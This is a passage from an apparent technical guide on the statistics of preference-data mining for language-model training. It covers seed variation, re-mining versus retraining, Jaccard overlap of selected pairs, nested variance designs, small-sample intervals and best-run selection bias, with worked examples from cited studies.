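Raters also need to be asked the right question, because the answer they prefer may not be the one they consider safer. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected votes from clinicians who compared two answers to a medical question and also rated each answer from −2 to +2 on criteria such as harmlessness and accuracy. Across the 5,168 comparisons suitable for this analysis, 46.0% of votes went to an answer that the clinician had rated no higher on harmlessness than the other. For accuracy,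 the figure was 39.0%. In 19.8% of comparisons, the preferred answer was rated no higher on any of the safety criteria.

Most of these cases were ties. Clinicians rated their preferred answer as less harmless in only 4.0% of votes, leaving 42.0% with equal ratings. Many of those ties may have involved two safe answers. The same person gave both the vote and the ratings, so a general liking for one answer could have raised its harmlessness rating and made contradictions look rarer than they were.

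Elhassan and colleagues also report that surface features explained slightly more of the variation in votes than accuracy and harmlessness did (a pseudo-$R^2$ of 0.588 against 0.551). This doesn't show that presentation swayed the clinicians more than safety, because the surface features include the clinicians' own ratings of clarity and completeness, which matter in a medical answer. The two sets of features also overlap heavily, since a model with all the features reached only 0.731. Still, the figures show that a preference vote is a poor substitute for a safety rating. If a builder mines pairs to make a model safer, the people who check the pairs should rate safety directly.

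## How re-sampling under different seeds changes the conclusions

A sweep over saved scores reuses one draw of responses and one set of grades. Rerunning the pipeline with the same settings but new seeds would replace some of the pairs and slightly change the trained model. Without knowing how large these differences are, the builder can't tell how much of a threshold's apparent effect is due to chance.

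### What a new seed can change

Papers often report results "over three seeds" without explaining what the seeds controlled. A seed can affect a mining pipeline at five points, and agreement between runs supports a different claim depending on which point the seed controlled.

| New seed for | What stays the same | What agreement between runs supports |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | The responses and scores for each prompt | The result doesn't depend on which prompts the builder drew |
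| Sampled responses | Prompts and scorer | The result doesn't depend on what the model happened to write |
| Judge's output | Prompts and responses | The labels don't depend on a single grading |
| Tie-breaking | All scores | It doesn't matter which of several equally scored pairs the program keeps |
| Training | The pairs | This particular dataset reliably produces the result |

Re-mining means running the whole process again with new responses and grades. It tests the mining procedure, whereas changing the training seed tests only one dataset from that procedure. Many published seed tests change only the training. For example, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) varied the order of the training data, the starting values of the small set of weights it trained, and the sampling in a later reinforcement-learning stage, but kept the training examples fixed. DPO generally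 made the models less sensitive to the seed. This is encouraging for someone with a finished dataset, but a second dataset from the same pipeline might still produce a different model.

Changing one source of randomness at a time helps show where variation comes from. In Arcuschin and colleagues' study of hidden biases, a language model writes altered versions of each job application. The researchers reran only that step under three seeds and kept the tested model at temperature 0, so any difference had to come from the wording of the alterations. None of the nine effects they checked changed sign, and most moved by less than a percentage point.

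Drawing random subsets of the saved pairs takes less compute than re-mining, but it is a weaker test. Two random 80% subsets of a dataset have about 80% of their pairs in common, so models trained on them will resemble each other more than models trained on independently mined data. The responses also aren't graded again, so if the judge gave an 8 to a response that it would usually grade as 6, that response has an 8 in every subset that includes it.

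For a simple average, such as the share of formatted winners, resampling whole prompts captures most of the chance variation, because grades that were high by chance enter or leave the sample with their prompts. But it can't show whether a prompt would yield the same pair again, or whether something shifted every grade in the original run.

### Why the pair count hardly moves

Suppose the builder saves the responses and has a noisy judge regrade them. Of 10,000 candidate pairs, 2,000 pass the mining rule every time, 2,000 pass half the time and 6,000 never pass. (These figures and those in the next table are calculations, not measurements.) If $p_i$ is the chance that a run keeps pair $i$, and the pairs are independent, the expected number of pairs kept is $\sum p_i = 3{,}000$ and its variance is $\sum p_i(1-p_i) = 500$. The standard deviation is about 22 pairs, less than 1% of the expected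 number.

The overlap is much less impressive. Two independent runs both keep pair $i$ with probability $p_i^2$, and at least one of them keeps it with probability $2p_i - p_i^2$. The expected Jaccard overlap is therefore approximately

$$J \approx \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i (2p_i - p_i^2)} = \frac{2{,}000 + 500}{2{,}000 + 1{,}500} \approx 0.71$$

Strictly, this is a ratio of two expected numbers rather than the expected value of the ratio, but with thousands of pairs the difference is negligible. Each run keeps about 1,000 of the uncertain pairs, and about half of those are missing from the next run. The same average count is compatible with almost any overlap:

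| How often runs keep the 10,000 candidates | Mean count | Standard deviation | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 always, the rest never | 3,000 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2,000 always, 2,000 half the time, the rest never | 3,000 | 22 | 0.71 |
| 6,000 half the time, the rest never | 3,000 | 39 | 0.33 |
| All of them 30% of the time | 3,000 | 46 | 0.18 |

Even a program that picks pairs at random (last row) would usually produce a count within 3% of the average, because independent errors largely cancel in a total. A shift that affects all pairs at once, such as a judge becoming slightly stricter, doesn't cancel. A large change in the count between two runs is therefore a good reason to look for a fault, but a small change doesn't show that the pairs are reliable.

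Where does $p_i$ come from? Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, studied detectors that flag inputs unlike their reference data. They estimate the chance that a verdict reverses by dividing the distance between score and threshold by the noise in the score. The same reasoning works for a minimum gap $\delta$. If a pair's gap averages $g$ over many gradings and has normally distributed noise with standard deviation $D$, the chance of keeping the pair is

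$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{g - \delta}{D}\right)$$

With a threshold of 2 and noise of $D = 0.6$, a pair with an average gap of 2.0 passes half the time, one with 2.6 passes 84% of the time, and one with 3.8 almost always passes. The overlap between seeds therefore depends on how many pairs have average gaps within one or two $D$ of the threshold.

Tie-breaking alone can have a large effect. In a pipeline like LLM-jp's, if 40% of prompts had two responses tied for best and no other ties, a new tie-breaking seed would leave the count unchanged but reduce the expected overlap to 0.67. Swapping one tied response for the other may well be harmless, since the judge rated them equally.

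Full re-mining needs a different comparison. The model writes new texts, so hardly any exact pairs recur even if the pipeline is completely stable. The builder can instead compare which prompts yield a pair, using the same formula with $p_i$ as the chance that prompt $i$ yields one, and can compare the mix of topics and the share of winners of each response type. (Low overlap between pairs doesn't by itself mean a different training result, as the two halves of Community Alignment users showed.)

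With several runs, the builder can calculate the overlap for each pair of runs and average them. Five runs give ten overlaps, but these aren't independent measurements, because each run contributes to four of them. Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026) faced this problem in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, when they asked language models to summarise the same customer feedback repeatedly. In one experiment, they left out one whole run at a time, recalculated the average, and used the spread of those averages to set an interval for the overall average. The same method would work for mined datasets.

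### When re-measuring looks like a seed effect

The best evidence on overlap between runs concerns the difficulty of maths problems, not preference pairs. Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?*, re-examined a claim that some problems are "unlearnable", meaning that a model occasionally solves them but barely improves during reinforcement learning. The label depends on a threshold for difficulty, which a problem meets if the model solves it in at most 10% of sampled attempts. A lucky or unlucky sample can therefore move a problem across the threshold, just as a noisy grade can move a preference pair.

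Chakma and colleagues found that most of the apparent disagreement between training seeds about which problems are difficult also appears when a single trained model is re-sampled. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 1,023 problems under five seeds. With 32 attempts per problem, the sets of difficult problems had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.751 between training seeds. When they tested a single trained model twice, changing only the sampled attempts, the overlap was 0.798. The disagreement (one minus the overlap) was 0.202 without retraining and 0.249 with it, so re-sampling reproduced about 81% of the apparent seed effect. With 128 attempts the figure was about 74%, although that comes from a single pair of training seeds.

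The 81% is a ratio of two disagreements, not a share of variance, so it doesn't follow that training caused the other 19%. Still, anyone who compared only the five trained models would have blamed training for disagreement that came mostly from the measurement. *Sparse concept attribution for histomorphological hypothesis generation from whole-slide classifiers* (2026) reports a similar result for models that classify tissue images. A language model described what each classifier had learned, and another graded the description. The grades had a standard deviation of 0.08 across training seeds, and 0.09 when the researchers froze one classifier and repeated only the description and grading.

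Chakma and colleagues also provide a real example in which the number of selected problems stays similar across seeds but the problems themselves change. From a fixed list of 292 difficult problems, they selected those that had earned some reward during training. Each of the five seeds yielded between 145 and 150 problems, but only 74 problems were in all five selections, while 228 were in at least one.

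A builder might respond to this instability by keeping only the pairs that pass in every run. That produces a small, fairly clean set but makes the rule stricter, because a pair near the threshold rarely passes five times in a row. Chakma and colleagues compared two ways of using 128 attempts per problem. When they pooled all the attempts and applied the threshold once, two independent evaluations had an overlap of 0.877. When they split the attempts into four blocks and required a problem to count as difficult in every block, the overlap fell to 0.791. For preference data, this favours averaging a response's grades and then applying the threshold once.

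Grading more attempts per problem increases the overlap, with diminishing returns. The researchers' model predicts an overlap of 0.73 with 16 attempts per problem and 0.80 with 40, but reaching 0.90 takes 242. They tested the model by recording predictions for 40 and 64 attempts before collecting the data. The predictions were 0.813 and 0.840, and the measured overlaps were 0.845 and 0.874, both within the stated intervals. These budgets apply only to that model and set of problems. A simpler model that matched the number of difficult problems but assumed they were all equally hard missed the measured overlaps by 0.19 to 0.53.

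*The Coin Flip Judge?* uses measured flip rates to recommend how many trials to run. If a judge prefers response A in 80% of independent trials, a majority vote of five will favor A 94% of the time. But if the judge prefers A only half the time, no number of votes will produce a stable label, and the builder should treat the pair as a tie.

Training results can be stable even when the mined preference sets are not. Chakma and colleagues trained models with two neighbouring definitions of difficulty, which removed 5.0% and 27.6% of the usable training signal. Averaged over five seeds each, the accuracies differed by less than a point. They note that their experiment couldn't reliably detect a difference that small, so it doesn't establish that the definitions are interchangeable.

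### A method that helps on one seed and harms on two

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *Phantom Gains* that a new seed can also reverse the conclusion about training. They studied self-training, in which a model learns from its own selected answers. In one version, Qwen3-8B answered each problem eight times, and the program kept the answers that agreed with the majority. Each run therefore mined its own training examples, so this test is closer to re-mining than one that only reshuffles a fixed dataset.

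Xu and colleagues counted the problems that the model could solve before training but not afterwards, and divided that count by the number it had newly learned to solve. A ratio below 1 means a net benefit. For majority-vote training, the three seeds gave ratios of 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, with accuracy changes of +4.0, −2.8 and −1.0 points. The method would have looked useful if only the first seed had been run. Another version, which kept answers that matched the known solution, gave a net benefit on every seed and raised accuracy by 5.6 to 6.9 points.

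The same instability appeared on a set of competition problems, where majority-vote training changed accuracy by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points in three runs. The runs retained 250, 251 and 251 examples in the first round, so the difference in sign could not have been predicted from these counts. Each round used only 256 problems, which left little room for the counts to differ.

Xu and colleagues measured how much change to expect from noise by putting an untrained copy of the model through the same evaluations as the trained ones. Any apparent gain or loss in this *measured null* had to be an artefact. When they judged each problem by a single answer at the lowest temperature, the untrained copy appeared to lose nine problems and gain six, a ratio of 1.5, which is about as bad as the worst majority-vote run. With 128 answers per problem, which is how they evaluated the trained models, the untrained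 copy lost one problem and gained none.

The null rate also needs repeated measurement. One statistic counted how many previously unsolved problems a model could now solve at least twice in 128 attempts. In a single comparison of the untrained model with itself, the rate was 0 out of 25. Xu and colleagues then evaluated the untrained model 11 times, which gave 110 comparisons (each evaluation can serve as "before" or "after"), and the average rate was 5.8%. Four evaluations weren't enough for a reliable estimate, because the rate ranged from 2.2% to 9.8% depending on which four they chose.

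A preference-data builder can measure how much results vary by seed alone by re-mining several times at the default settings and comparing the runs on the same measures as in the threshold sweep. If two runs at a minimum gap of 2 typically differ by 4 percentage points in their share of formatted winners, the seed alone could explain a 3-point difference between gaps of 2 and 3. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports rerunning one training recipe with different seeds and finding that the variation between runs was about twice the ±3.4 points expected from the size of the benchmark. Its authors concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their experiments to resolve.

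### Several re-minings, several training runs each

To separate the effects of mining and training, the builder can use a nested design: re-mine $m$ times and train $k$ models on each resulting dataset. The score of the $j$th model trained on the $i$th dataset is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + M_i + T_{ij}$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $M_i$ is the effect of that dataset and $T_{ij}$ is the remaining variation from training and evaluation. If the two effects are independent and have variances $\sigma_M^2$ and $\sigma_T^2$, the variance of the overall average is

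$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar y) = \frac{\sigma_M^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_T^2}{mk}$$

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) uses a similar formula for game-playing agents, with separate terms for training seeds, game maps and evaluation noise. In the formula for mining, extra training runs reduce only the second term. Ten models trained on one dataset may give a very precise estimate of how good that dataset is, but they cannot be used to estimate $\sigma_M^2$.

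An invented example shows how to split the variance. A builder re-mines four times and trains three models on each dataset. Models trained on the same dataset have an average variance of 1.0, which estimates $\sigma_T^2$. The four dataset averages have a variance of 1.69. One third of the training variance remains in each of those averages, so

$$\sigma_M^2 \approx 1.69 - \frac{1.0}{3} = 1.36$$

Mining thus accounts for about 58% of the variance of a single run. A 95% interval for the overall average has a half-width of 2.1 points, using the four dataset averages as the data. Treating the 12 models as independent would give only 0.9 points, which is far too optimistic. (If the subtraction gives a negative number, the usual estimate of $\sigma_M^2$ is zero, although with four datasets that is weak evidence that mining doesn't matter.)

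With the same variances and 12 training runs in total, the allocation matters a lot:

| Re-minings | Training runs on each | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.56 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.44 |

Re-mining the data twelve times and training once on each set gives the most precise average, but it can't separate variation due to mining from variation due to training. Re-mining six times and training twice on each set seems a sensible compromise if the builder can sample and grade responses that often.

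Fixing some of the training seeds may not remove much noise. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained five models with new starting weights and a new data order, five with only new starting weights and five with only a new order. The standard deviations of the final loss were 0.0082, 0.0076 and 0.0072 respectively. If the variances from the two sources added, changing both should have given a standard deviation of about 0.0105. The paper explains that a small disturbance is enough to cause most of the variation. Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so these figures don't rule out that the variances add, but they are a reason not to assume that fixing one seed halves the variance.

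Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the effect of a choice that every run shares. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) distinguishes random variation, which shrinks with repetition, from the effects of choices such as the judge model, temperature and scoring method.

### Sharing seeds across settings

To compare two thresholds, the builder should apply both to the same newly generated responses and grades, train one model on each resulting dataset with the same training seed, and subtract one model's score from the other's. An unusually good set of responses tends to raise both scores, so its effect largely cancels in the difference. Repeating the procedure with new responses gives another difference. Sharing seeds may help less when the thresholds select very different datasets, because the same training seed then produces a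 different sequence of examples.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trains models to describe their internal activations in words, used this approach to measure the gain from DPO. For each of five seeds, it subtracted the score before DPO from the score afterwards. The differences varied across seeds by much less than the average gain.

Each threshold also needs to be tested with the same seeds. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) studied how compression affects the fairness of speech models. It first compared the variation among six seeds at one compression level with the variation among five compression levels at one seed, but later noted that these measured different things. In a balanced comparison of three seeds at each of three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance in the gap between ethnic groups, and compression for 8.3%. But compression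 accounted for 87.5% of the variance in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap.

Researchers can also cross random data construction with training seeds. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on targets that expressed how strong each preference was. To test whether it mattered which pair received which target, they shuffled the targets in three independent ways and used the same three training seeds for each shuffle. A single lucky shuffle or training run was therefore unlikely to determine the result. Lin and colleagues kept the response pairs fixed, but a builder could do the same with three mined datasets.

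### An interval from three seeds

*Learning Where It Matters* (Cho, Kim and Kim, 2026) compares two preference-training methods by training Mistral-Instruct 7B with each under seeds 1, 2 and 3. The paper's own method, GAPO, gives less weight to preference pairs whose margin shrinks sharply when the model's weights change slightly. The other, SimPO, is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. On AlpacaEval 2, the raw win rate was 38.19% for GAPO (standard deviation 0.48) and 33.83% for SimPO (standard deviation 1.40).

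The difference is 4.36 points. Its standard error, treating the two groups as independent, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.48^2 + 1.40^2}{3}} = 0.85$$

With so few runs, the standard deviations are uncertain, so a 95% interval must extend about 3.6 standard errors on either side instead of the usual 2. Welch's method, which allows the two groups to have different variances, gives an interval of about 1.3 to 7.4 points. GAPO's advantage is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain, and supporting a claim that it exceeds 3 points would require more runs.

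Cho and colleagues report the length-adjusted win rate for each seed separately, which allows a paired comparison. GAPO led by 3.45, 3.46 and 2.29 points, an average of 3.07, with a paired interval from 1.4 to 4.7. An unpaired interval would be wider, from 0.2 to 5.9. Both methods did best on seed 3 and worst on seed 1, so comparing them within each seed removed much of the variation, though with only three seeds that agreement could be partly luck.

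All these runs used the same preference pairs, and the seeds varied only the training. The intervals therefore apply to GAPO's advantage on that dataset. Mining the data again could change the advantage by more than the intervals suggest.

### Comparing a threshold with the seeds

A common argument is that a threshold doesn't matter because its effect is smaller than the variation between seeds. This gets the logic wrong, since a noisy enough experiment would make every threshold look harmless. The better approach is to estimate the threshold's effect with an interval and compare it with the tolerance set in advance:

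- If the whole interval is within the tolerance, the threshold's effect is too small to matter for that conclusion.
- If the whole interval is outside the tolerance, the conclusion depends on the threshold.
- If the interval crosses the tolerance, the builder needs more re-minings.

For example, suppose an effect of 2 points in either direction would matter, and the paired differences between two thresholds average 0.8 points with a standard deviation of 1. Six re-minings would give an interval from −0.2 to 1.8, which excludes an effect that large. With the same average and standard deviation, three re-minings would give an interval from −1.7 to 3.3, which doesn't exclude one.

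The same runs can support a conclusion about one measure but not another. *QLPO* (2026) tests a reinforcement-learning method meant to shorten a model's reasoning. Over three seeds with a 7-billion-parameter model, average accuracy was 69.0% with the new method and 68.7% with the old one, while average response length fell from 9,256 to 6,753 tokens. Applying Welch's method to the published figures gives an interval of −0.7 to 1.3 points for the difference in accuracy and about 260 to 4,740 tokens for the reduction in length. The runs support the claim that responses got shorter, but they support a claim of unchanged accuracy only if a 1.3-point change is small enough to ignore.

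Changing the seed can also shift scores on a subset of questions more than it shifts the overall score. *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning about sequences of events, includes two SimPO models trained on the same data with different seeds. Both scored 57.2% overall, but they scored 57.0% and 55.0% on questions with four events. For another training method, KTO, the four-event scores were 35.0% and 41.5%, a difference of 13 answers out of 200, while the overall scores differed by only 2.5 points. Conclusions about four-event questions should therefore be judged against the seed variation on those questions rather than in the overall score.

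### Picking the best run

If a builder tries several seeds and settings and publishes the best result, that score is likely to be partly luck. If five settings are equally good and single runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five runs will score about 1.2 points above the true average. With five seeds at each setting, the best of the 25 runs will score about 2 points above it. Comparing that run with a baseline trained once would show an apparent gain of about 2 points even if the method were no better than the baseline.

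Averaging over seeds before choosing a setting reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. In the same example, the best of five settings, each averaged over five seeds, would still look about 0.5 points better than it is. The builder should therefore choose the setting on one group of re-minings, report its performance on new ones, and allow the baseline the same number of attempts.

Cho and colleagues partly follow this practice. They developed GAPO with seed 42 and report that seed separately from the other three. With seed 42, GAPO's length-adjusted win rate was 35.70%, the same as in their main results. That is higher than in any of the three later runs, which averaged 34.51%. The development seed would score highest of the four by chance a quarter of the time, and SimPO's score for seed 42 was also above its later average. GAPO's lead over SimPO in raw win rate was slightly smaller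 in the main results (3.9 points) than over the three new seeds (4.36 points). The development seed may have inflated GAPO's absolute score, but there is little sign that it created the advantage over SimPO.
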